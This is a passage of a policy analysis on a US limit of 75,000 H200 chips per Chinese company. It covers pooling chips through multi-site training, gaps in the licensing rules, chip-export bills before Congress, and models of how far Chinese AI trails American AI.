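The last column assumes that each company loses half its compute under the new rule. That is reasonable for ByteDance, which planned to spend 55% of its 2025 budget abroad, although the exemption for recommendation systems should reduce the loss. It may be too pessimistic for Alibaba, which makes its own chips and had more reason to keep its compute in China.

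| Company and chips | Other compute before the rule (H100-equivalents) | Added before the rule | Added if the rule removes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 10,000 H200s (reported deliveries) | 230,000–450,000 | 2–4% | 4–9% |
| ByteDance, 75,000 H200s | 230,000–450,000 | 17–33% | 33–65% |
| ByteDance, 75,000 H200s and 75,000 MI325Xs | 230,000–450,000 | 39–76% | 77–151% |
| Alibaba, 75,000 H200s | 210,000–430,000 | 17–36% | 35–71% |
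| Alibaba, 950,000 H200s (requested) | 210,000–430,000 | 220–450% | 440–900% |

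## Does a limit per company restrain China more than a national total?

A limit per company restricts how large a training run one Chinese company can do, as long as companies don't combine their chips. It barely limits how many people Chinese companies can serve.

If the only limit were one million H200s for all of China, one company could in theory buy them all and do 31 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 90 days, about three times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. With 75,000 chips, it could do 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. But no company was likely to get a million chips. In January, Beijing approved an average of about 133,000 each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, enough for 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and the cap cuts that by less than half.

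### What the limit assumes

Hawkins and King reported that the cap came partly from officials' worry that a million H200s in one place would make one of the world's largest supercomputers. Such a cluster would have about as much computing power as OpenAI's site in Abilene and two-thirds as much as Colossus 2.

The argument for a limit per company holds only if the largest training runs need more chips than one company is allowed to buy, companies will not or cannot pool their chips, and each limit covers a whole corporate group.

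The double licences for ByteDance and Tencent show that BIS has not kept to the assumption about groups. Distributors are another gap, because a limit on a distributor doesn't limit any AI developer unless BIS also counts the chips against the final user. Lenovo and Foxconn were among the licensed buyers, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

Ownership can be hard to define too. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in the AI start-up Moonshot, for example. If the limit covered only subsidiaries, Moonshot would have its own allowance.

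### Do the best models need that many chips?

Only the largest training runs would need more H200s than the cap allows one company. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the scale of GPT-6 Astra, would need about 325,000 H200s to finish in 90 days, which is more than four companies' allowances. But 75,000 would be plenty for most of the Claude models of 2026.

A better argument for dividing the chips, which officials are not reported to have made, is that rival labs repeat many of each other's experiments. Experiments take up most of a lab's research compute, so ten companies with 75,000 chips each would probably learn less than one company with 750,000. But Chinese labs reduce this duplication by publishing their methods and hiring each other's researchers, and ten labs may try a wider range of ideas than one.

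### Could several companies train one model?

The technical obstacles to training across several sites are getting smaller. Sites that exchange corrections after every training step need very fast connections, and one slow site delays all the others.

A method from Google DeepMind called DiLoCo lets the sites exchange results much less often. All sites start from the same weights, θ. Each site *m* trains alone on its own text for *H* steps, which gives it slightly different weights, θₘ. The sites then compare how far each has moved and take the average over all *M* sites:

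Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

Subtracting Δ from θ would average the sites' weights. DiLoCo gets better models by also using earlier averages, so that the shared weights keep moving in a direction that has worked so far. The sites then continue training from the new weights.

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If a training step lasts 20 seconds, sending all the weights between sites after every step would require a connection of 800 gigabits per second. Sending them every 100 steps would require only 8. At that interval, even a model with 6.4 trillion weights, about the size that 75,000 H200s could train in 90 days, would need only about 50 gigabits per second.

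Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also removes the need for sites to wait for each other. Each site sends its results to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived, so the other sites can keep training if one fails. The program gives more weight to sites that have processed more text.

The researchers simulated a cluster of 300,000 chips, as many as four Chinese companies could buy under the cap. The chips spent 80% of their time on useful work as one tightly linked group and 93% as four separate groups. The real advantage of splitting them would be smaller, because the simulation assumes that each chip fails about once a year. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, it had about one interruption for every six years of chip time.

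The sites can use different chips. ByteDance could run its H200s as one group and its MI325Xs as another, so a single run might get closer to the 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that its two licences allow on paper. But the two groups would need different software, which the researchers did not test.

#### How good are the resulting models?

Models trained across several sites are about as good as models trained at a single site, at the sizes researchers have tried. Google used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second. The model matched the quality of single-site training, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a related method for training models with over 100 billion weights on separate clusters with slow connections.

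These results might not carry over to the largest models, which have trillions of weights. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which such methods worked better as models grew. Adding sites also has diminishing returns, because the copies learn at the same time and can't build on each other's progress until the next exchange.

Google and Microsoft already train models across several sites, but each runs its own project. Companies that pooled their chips would have to agree on the model's design, and each would end up with a complete copy. They could keep their training data private, because each site would train on its own text. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete for the same customers, and for now that rivalry is probably a bigger obstacle to pooling their chips than the technology is. There is no public sign that they plan to train a flagship model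 together.

### Do the licences allow pooling or renting?

The January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes it difficult for one Chinese company to transfer its H200s to another, because the transfer would need a new licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

Renting is easier. ByteDance could use a licensed data-centre operator's H200s in addition to its own if the exporter had listed ByteDance as a customer, BIS had not objected and the operator's licence had no stricter terms. Licence terms are mostly secret, and companies have disputed them. In February, Nvidia had still not accepted the customer-screening condition for a ByteDance licence, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026).

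Companies could train a model together, each using its own chips and sending only weights to its partners. But the rule restricts sharing weights with users not named in the licence, at least for companies that sell cloud computing, as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance do.

Read literally, that condition would also stop Alibaba from publishing the weights of a Qwen model trained on H200s. Publishing weights is the most efficient way for Chinese companies to share the benefits of their chips, because only one company has to train the model and all the others can build on it.

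BIS would struggle to enforce the terms of a limit per company. Model weights are files that companies can easily share, and there seems to be little checking after the chips are delivered. The best deterrent is probably that a company caught breaking the terms could lose access to future chips.

### Could Beijing give the chips to one laboratory?

Beijing can decide which companies import chips, but it can't change the buyer named in an American licence. It approved the first three companies individually and put others on a waiting list, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*. For one laboratory to use most of the chips, Beijing would have to persuade the licensed buyers to rent out their computing power or join a common project. It might well succeed, since those companies stopped buying the H20 when Beijing told them to.

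Much of the stock may already be in Hong Kong. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* reports that Beijing told companies to keep most of their licensed chips there, and that engineers on the mainland could use them remotely. Data centres in Hong Kong are close enough together for very fast connections, so joint training would be easier there than across mainland China, if the city had room for them.

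So far, Beijing has spread the chips across companies. Reported deliveries are about 10,000 per company, far below the American cap of 75,000, so the cap adds no further restraint.

### Why does the limit hardly affect inference?

Each request to an AI model needs only one copy of the model, and a copy of DeepSeek R1 fits on eight H200s. The copies don't have to communicate with each other, so it makes little difference whether they belong to one company or ten.

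A million H200s running DeepSeek R1 could process roughly 85 to 430 trillion tokens a day. Splitting those chips among fourteen companies would barely change the total. Some capacity would be wasted when one company's chips were idle while another's service was overloaded, but companies could avoid much of this by renting chips to each other. Users can also switch to a different chatbot when their usual one is slow.

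Only a national total limits this kind of use. The same is true of many military uses, since an army may need only a few servers to run a finished model. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reported that Representative Brian Mast, who sponsored one of the bills to restrict chip exports, has argued that the issue is "the future of military warfare". A limit of 75,000 chips per company does very little to address that concern.

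The limit per company could have lowered the national total if large companies had been the only serious buyers, as seemed likely in March. But BIS then licensed enough other buyers to use up most of the one-million ceiling.

### Should the United States sell the chips at all?

Nvidia argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers write software for the chips they have, which makes those chips more useful to others. If Chinese companies had to use Huawei's chips, they would improve Huawei's software and pay for its next generation of hardware. Huawei could then compete with Nvidia around the world. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Jensen Huang persuaded Trump with this argument, and that "plenty of people" disagreed.

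The administration also thought the risk was low because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance, according to a source cited in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market with them to overwhelm Huawei.

Huawei can build a comparable system by linking a larger number of weaker chips, but the number of systems matters more. A million H200s would add about two and a half times as much computing power as the average forecast for Huawei's entire 2026 production.

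Critics in Congress and at research institutes answer that Chinese companies will buy every chip they can get from both Nvidia and Huawei. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, H200 sales add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's revenue.

MERICS writes that Chinese AI chips are not yet plentiful or powerful enough to meet local demand. Shaojun Wei, vice-chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, has said that imports could ease the shortage. Beijing has considered making companies buy Chinese chips alongside their imports, in which case each H200 sale could also help Huawei sell its own chips.

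Nvidia's argument is stronger over several years. Huawei may eventually be able to make more chips than it can easily sell, and developers who learned to use its chips during the shortage might not switch back to Nvidia. MERICS reports that smaller Chinese companies are already moving towards domestic chips.

Beijing's import limits offer some support to both sides. Chinese officials would have little reason to restrict the H200 if they thought Huawei would sell just as many chips anyway, so they seem to share Nvidia's view that unlimited sales would take business from Huawei. But the limits also let Beijing prevent that, by admitting enough H200s to help with training while reserving inference for Chinese chips. For Washington, this would be close to the worst combination, because China's best labs would get the chips they most need and Huawei would keep its market.

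The 75,000-chip cap fits poorly with Nvidia's theory that selling chips to China takes customers from Huawei. If that is the aim, the United States should sell the most chips to the biggest customers. Under the cap, ByteDance could spend only a seventh of its 2026 budget for Nvidia chips on H200s, and Huawei is an obvious choice for much of the rest.

Two Republican House chairmen, Mast and Rick Crawford, said after a classified briefing in April that export controls had "strengthened America's advantage in the AI Arms Race". Their statement, published by the House Intelligence Committee, contains no figures, and Mast already wanted tighter controls. But it suggests that the CIA and the National Security Agency, which took part in the briefing, had not convinced them that the controls were backfiring.

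### What would other limits do?

The table compares several policies, assuming that one company buys as many chips as each policy allows and trains for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Policy | Largest run by one company (10²⁶ FLOP) | Licensed compute for all of China (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| No sales | 0 | 0 |
| One million H200s in total | 31 | 1 million |
| 400,000 H200s in total | 12 | 400,000 |
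| One million H200s in total, 75,000 per company | 2.3 | 1 million |
| One million chips in total, 75,000 H200s and 75,000 MI325Xs per company | 5.4 | about 1.2 million |

**Banning H200 sales to China** would be the simplest policy to enforce, and Representative Gregory Meeks introduced a bill to do so in December 2025. Nvidia has stopped shipping the chips, so the current situation is close to a ban. Under a ban, Chinese companies would still have smuggled, rented and domestic chips.

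A national total alone would allow a much larger single training run than a limit per company, but companies couldn't get around it by using subsidiaries or pooling chips. With 400,000 H200s for all of China, a run using every licensed chip could reach at most 12 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A low total therefore restrains China more reliably than a low limit per company with a high total, though combining a low total with a low limit per company would be stricter still.

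**A limit on computing power** would stop an MI325X from counting the same as a slower H200. A company could buy 75,000 H200s, about 57,000 MI325Xs, or a mixture. BIS could do this easily, because its November rule on renting chips abroad already measures computing power this way. But the measure ignores memory speed, which often matters more than computing power for inference.

**Rental under American control** would keep the chips outside China. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can take back an exported chip. Nvidia would still earn money, and Chinese developers would still use its software. Supervision tools are also improving. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track chips for government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

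Rental has serious drawbacks, though. Chinese companies could rent chips newer than the H200, and a cloud provider may not know what its customer is training. Rental is also unpopular in Congress. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, called it "unacceptable" that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in South-East Asia (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

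### The two bills in Congress

On 5 December 2026, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act were close to passing, but neither was law. Congressional leaders had agreed to include both in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a "significant endorsement". Both chambers still had to pass the final text, and Trump had to sign it.

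#### The AI Overwatch Act

This bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS could still license H200s case by case, but only after the Commerce Department certified to Congress that the sales would not reduce American supply, break existing rules on users or help unauthorised parties gain remote access, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Faisal reports that Congress would have 30 days to block a licence and that the bill also deals with Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres.

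The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version by 42 votes to 2, despite opposition from David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. That version would let Congress block a licence with a joint resolution. The president can veto such resolutions, as Trump did with three against arms sales in 2019, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. Representative Darrell Issa worried about delays and said that "Congress is not a good regulator".

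None of the reported provisions sets a limit per company. The 75,000-chip cap would therefore remain a licensing practice that officials could change without asking Congress, though lawmakers would have a month to object to a larger licence.

According to Chow (2026), Beijing has denounced the export measures as a threat to global supply chains.

#### The Chip Security Act

This bill is mainly about smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he "regretfully" did believe computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

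The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips. This could be software that checks a chip's location or regular inspections of the buyer's site, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman points out that a company could hide things before an inspection if it knew the date.

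Inspections could help enforce the cap by showing whether a buyer still had its 75,000 chips, and location checks might reveal that some had moved to another company's data centre. But these checks would not detect two companies exchanging weights over a network, because every chip would still be in its approved place.

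## Would the cap change how far Chinese AI trails American AI?

With all 75,000 H200s, a large Chinese company might narrow its gap with the American leaders by one to four months, according to a simple model that assumes they differ only in compute. The 10,000 chips that several companies reportedly received would narrow it by a week or two. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind on public tests. In US government tests earlier in the year, other Chinese models were six to eight months behind.

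### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most researchers measure the capability lag as the time between a Chinese model's release and the release of the first American model that scored as well.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Kimi scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before that date. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no other open-weight model had scored higher than Kimi. The best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

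Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models were four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at 5 points on 1 September.

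Mozilla also used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. Open models were 4.4 months behind on that measure.

#### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, estimates longer lags. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models that were only two months old.

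CAISI borrows its method from school examinations, where examiners have to work out how good the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from its results, giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

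The next Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did better. It was released in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In hacking alone, it was about four months behind.

Other estimates for hacking are similar. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a later model, GLM-5.3.

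| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 2 at release, 3 a month later |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | best open and closed models | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | open and closed models on METR's tasks | 4.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | about 6 |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6–7 |
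| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | best Chinese and American models | 7 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | about 8 |

### Why do the estimates differ?

The estimated gap depends most on the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and GLM-5.2 six.

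Some of CAISI's tests are secret, so developers can't prepare for them. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, compared with 61% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, all three scored between 91% and 96%. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones.

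Some of the difference is probably due to Chinese developers tuning their models to public benchmarks, by training on similar questions or even on the tests themselves, though American developers have the same temptation. But this can't explain all of it, because GLM-5.2 also did poorly on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill, where it scored 21% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. Chinese models may be weaker at long practical tasks than at answering questions.

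Easy tests also hide gaps. GLM-5.2 and every American model it was compared with scored at least 95% on CAISI's three mathematics tests, so those tests can hardly separate them. Stanford's 2026 AI Index calls for caution for the same reason. It put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported, which could be a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

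Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its conclusion largely on one kind of test, building the visible parts of websites. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at this when it was released in July. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was much weaker than the best American models at hacking. It didn't take full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while they did so in 20 on average. These results were preliminary and came from a small set of tests in one field, so they don't settle how good Kimi K3 was overall.

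#### Different ways to count the months

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so an American model rarely has exactly the same score as a given Chinese model. A researcher can compare the Chinese model with the next American model above or below it, or draw a smooth line through the scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends the smooth line because the other two methods make the gap look too long or too short.

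In Epoch AI's data, the size of the lag depends on how it is measured. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level in November 2025. The best models had been gaining about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so the average gap of 8 points amounts to a lag of almost seven months. Yet Epoch's own average for the period is four months.

Raschka adds a little more to the measured gap by counting from when developers publish a model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish its weights by 27 July. His method also leaves out Chinese models that developers offer only through their own servers, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

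#### Models that nobody outside has tested

American companies have often finished a model months before selling it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Every model that later matched o3 was almost four months further behind if the gap is measured from the announcement instead of the release. Raschka warns that the labs may have reached his scores earlier with private models.

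Chinese companies also hold models back before release, so the public figures understate the lag only if American companies wait longer. That seems likely for the strongest models, because American companies have more reason to worry about misuse and copying. The lag between the laboratories' internal models could then be several months longer than the lag between their released ones. For most purposes, three to eight months between released models is a reasonable estimate for late 2026.

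### How much of the lag comes from compute?

Chinese developers mostly blame the gap on a shortage of advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said that the model had less world knowledge than its leading American rivals because it was trained with less compute. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders in the next three to five years at 20% or less.

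Developers have an interest in saying this, since it is more comfortable to blame a shortage of chips than a shortage of ideas. Beijing's behaviour is better evidence, because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips yet prepared in July to let some of them import H200s. According to analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), the aim was to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck". The companies had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't meet their needs.

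But compute doesn't explain the whole gap, because many American companies have the chips and still trail. Amazon owns one of the largest AI data centres in the United States. Its Ergo model, the best American open-weight model in December, was 177 days behind the leader by Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. xAI's Grok 4 used almost eight times as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-5, by Epoch AI's estimates, yet scored slightly lower on Epoch's index.

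#### Better algorithms

Chinese developers use their compute efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. It also matched Grok 4, which was six months older and was trained with about 86 times as much compute.

Two models from the summer of 2025 allow a fairer comparison because they used almost the same compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 146 on the index, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released less than two weeks later, scored 141. OpenAI gave gpt-oss away and may have kept its best methods for the models it sells, and Alibaba may have tuned Qwen more closely to the tests. Still, the comparison gives no sign that Chinese methods were far behind.

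#### Learning from American models

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, could explain how Chinese companies do so well with so little compute. The American company pays for the experiments and the large training run, and the Chinese company learns from the finished model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's poor hacking results fit the accusation. A model trained on another model's answers can learn only from the answers it gets, and American companies block many requests for help with hacking. This is weak evidence at best, because Moonshot may just not have trained K3 for hacking.

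Distillation would also set a minimum lag. A company can't start copying a model until it has access to it, and then needs time to collect the model's outputs, train on them and test the result. A fast copier would probably lag by about two or three months. Extra chips could shorten the training, but the company would still have to wait for the American release.

#### Talent and data

Talent is probably not the main problem. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, compared with three leading American ones. But those Chinese developers have to divide the country's chips among themselves, so a typical Chinese lab is further behind its American rivals in compute than the national totals suggest.

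Data may become more important. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects closed labs to pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. A company with more paying customers doing difficult work gets better feedback, and the revenue pays for more chips. Chinese companies have many users, but ordinary chats are less useful for training a model to do long professional tasks.

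No one can say exactly how much of the lag each cause explains. More compute would help with several of these causes, because companies also use chips to run the experiments that improve algorithms and to serve the users who provide data.

### How many months are 75,000 chips worth?

Suppose that the leading laboratory's compute grows *g*-fold each year and that a follower has 1/*R* as much. The leader had that amount *T* years ago, when its compute was smaller by a factor of *g* to the power *T*. Setting *g* to the power *T* equal to *R* gives:

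T = ln R / ln g

If compute grows fivefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 1.4 years behind. Doubling the follower's compute would shorten that lag by about five months.

#### How fast does training compute grow?

The compute used for the largest known training run has grown three- to fourfold a year. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or 3.9-fold a year. Including GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, lowers the average to about threefold a year.

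The supply of chips shows a similar trend. The amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The largest single site has grown slightly more than threefold a year. The table below uses *g* = 4. With *g* = 3, all its results in months would be about a quarter larger.

Growth at individual companies is much less regular. OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 in 2025 and then perhaps 15 times as much for GPT-6 Astra.

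#### The cases

The table assumes the leader has 2.25 million H100-equivalents, 30 times the cap. The follower is a company like ByteDance, with 340,000 H100-equivalents besides any licensed chips. That figure is the middle of the range estimated from its spending. The last three columns assume that the November rule on renting chips abroad removes half of them. The table also assumes that both companies divide their compute between training, experiments and users in the same way.

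| Licensed chips | R before the rule | Months behind | Months saved | R after the rule | Months behind | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 16.4 | – | 13.2 | 22.4 | – |
| 10,000 H200s | 6.4 | 16.1 | 0.3 | 12.5 | 21.9 | 0.5 |
| 75,000 H200s | 5.4 | 14.6 | 1.7 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| 75,000 H200s and 75,000 MI325Xs | 4.4 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 16.3 | 6.1 |
| 950,000 H200s | 1.7 | 4.8 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 16.3 |

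The estimate of how many months the chips would save is more reliable than the estimate of how many months the follower is behind, because it depends only on how much the chips add to the follower's existing compute, not on how much compute the leader has. Across the full range of estimates for ByteDance's other compute, 75,000 H200s would save between 1.4 and 4.3 months.

The result also depends on whether the other chips work well for training. If ByteDance had only 75,000 H100-equivalents usable in a large training run, the H200s would double its training compute and save six months. A start-up with 25,000 would save a year, but few start-ups could afford 75,000 H200s.

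Selling 75,000 chips shortens the lag by 1.7 to 3.2 months in the table, compared with no sales. The cap lengthens the lag by 2.3 to 3.6 months compared with selling the 200,000 that ByteDance and Alibaba each told Nvidia they were interested in, and by 10 to 13 months compared with meeting Alibaba's request for 950,000, although Alibaba was unlikely to get or use that many quickly. Because deliveries have reached only about 10,000 per company, the cap has so far made no difference.

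### Why is the measured lag so much shorter?

In the model, the Chinese company trails American AI by 15 to 22 months if it has no more than 75,000 licensed chips. The measured lag is three to eight months, so the model clearly leaves something out.

The largest omission is better methods. Developers learn to get more from the same compute every year, and a follower can adopt many of these improvements without repeating the work. If methods improve *a*-fold a year and the follower adopts them immediately, the lag becomes:

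T = ln R / (ln g + ln a)

The follower benefits because the American model it has to match used less compute than today's leaders have, and older methods. If *a* is 3, which is plausible but uncertain, the company with no H200s is 9 to 12 months behind instead of 16 to 22. This is much closer to CAISI's estimates. Delays in adopting new methods would lengthen the lag, and distillation would shorten it.

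The same correction reduces the value of the chips. With *a* = 3, 75,000 H200s save only one to two months.

The mismatch also arises because final training runs use only a small part of a laboratory's compute. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a large Chinese company could train a model of that size without H200s. The benchmarks compare finished models, so they leave out much of what American companies do with their extra chips.

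Past training runs also suggest that the lag depends less on compute than the model assumes. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2024, and Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ thirteen months later. The compute used for these leading open Chinese models grew only about 1.7-fold a year, far more slowly than the American record for training compute. Under the model's assumptions, the lag should have grown, but on Artificial Analysis's index it shrank from nearly ten months to between two and three and a half.

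The trend may not continue. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has almost three times as many weights as Kimi K2, so Chinese developers are probably using up their capacity to build larger models with the chips they already own.

### What have others forecast?

Published forecasts are mostly about China's total compute, and their results depend heavily on the assumed number of chips. CNAS estimated that the January rule's 50% limit would allow sales of about 900,000 H200-equivalents, compared with its average forecast of 390,000 for Huawei's production in 2026. On those figures, H200 sales and Huawei's production together would give China more than three times as much new compute as Huawei's production alone.

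The effect on all of China's compute would be smaller, because Chinese companies already had 2–2.5 million H100-equivalents in March. Another 900,000, which is almost exactly the amount BIS later licensed, would add 36–45%. In the model with *g* = 4, that is worth about three months. But the 89,000–122,000 H200s that Nvidia had probably sold by late October would add only 4–6%, which is worth 9 to 16 days.

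Rhodium Group's more recent forecast is that the United States could have 12 times as much compute as China in 2027, rather than about 6 times, if Washington stops smuggling and foreign rentals as well as H200 sales. The lower figure fits the record so far. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or roughly seven times as much to the United States.

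In the model, doubling the American lead in compute from 6 to 12 times would add six months to the Chinese lag. The H200 licences can account for only part of this. Rentals and smuggling have probably brought Chinese companies far more compute than the few licensed chips delivered so far.

Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month gap would be three times Raschka's figure for December but only slightly more than CAISI found in May, so whether it would mean a real decline depends on which tests one trusts.

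### Can followers simply copy?

If Chinese developers can cheaply copy whatever American developers have just released, neither the cap nor the chips matter much. There is a lot of truth in this argument. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, according to Epoch AI research described by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Matching an expensive new model a few months later can cost a small fraction of what it cost to develop.

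But copying American models could become harder, because American companies are trying to stop distillation and could keep more of their best models for internal use. Chinese developers would then have to find more of the methods themselves, which takes experiments and therefore chips. In that case, the cap would matter more than the record of the last two years suggests.

Copying is also a poor way to take the lead. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible. To overtake OpenAI or Anthropic, a company would need its own discoveries and probably its own very large training runs, and having 75,000 chips rather than 950,000 could decide whether it succeeds.

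### Does the largest training run matter most?

The model compares total compute, so its estimate is the same whether a company uses its chips for one large training run or for thousands of experiments. This simplification is reasonable because experiments take most of a laboratory's research compute. But if the largest run is especially important, for example because certain abilities appear only in very large models, a cap per company would hold back the Chinese leaders more than the table suggests.

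Benchmark scores may not reflect the importance of inference. Testing a model takes little compute, so a company can match an American score while having far too few chips to offer that model to a hundred million people. Justin Lin was essentially complaining about this shortage when he said Alibaba had to choose between serving its customers and improving its models.

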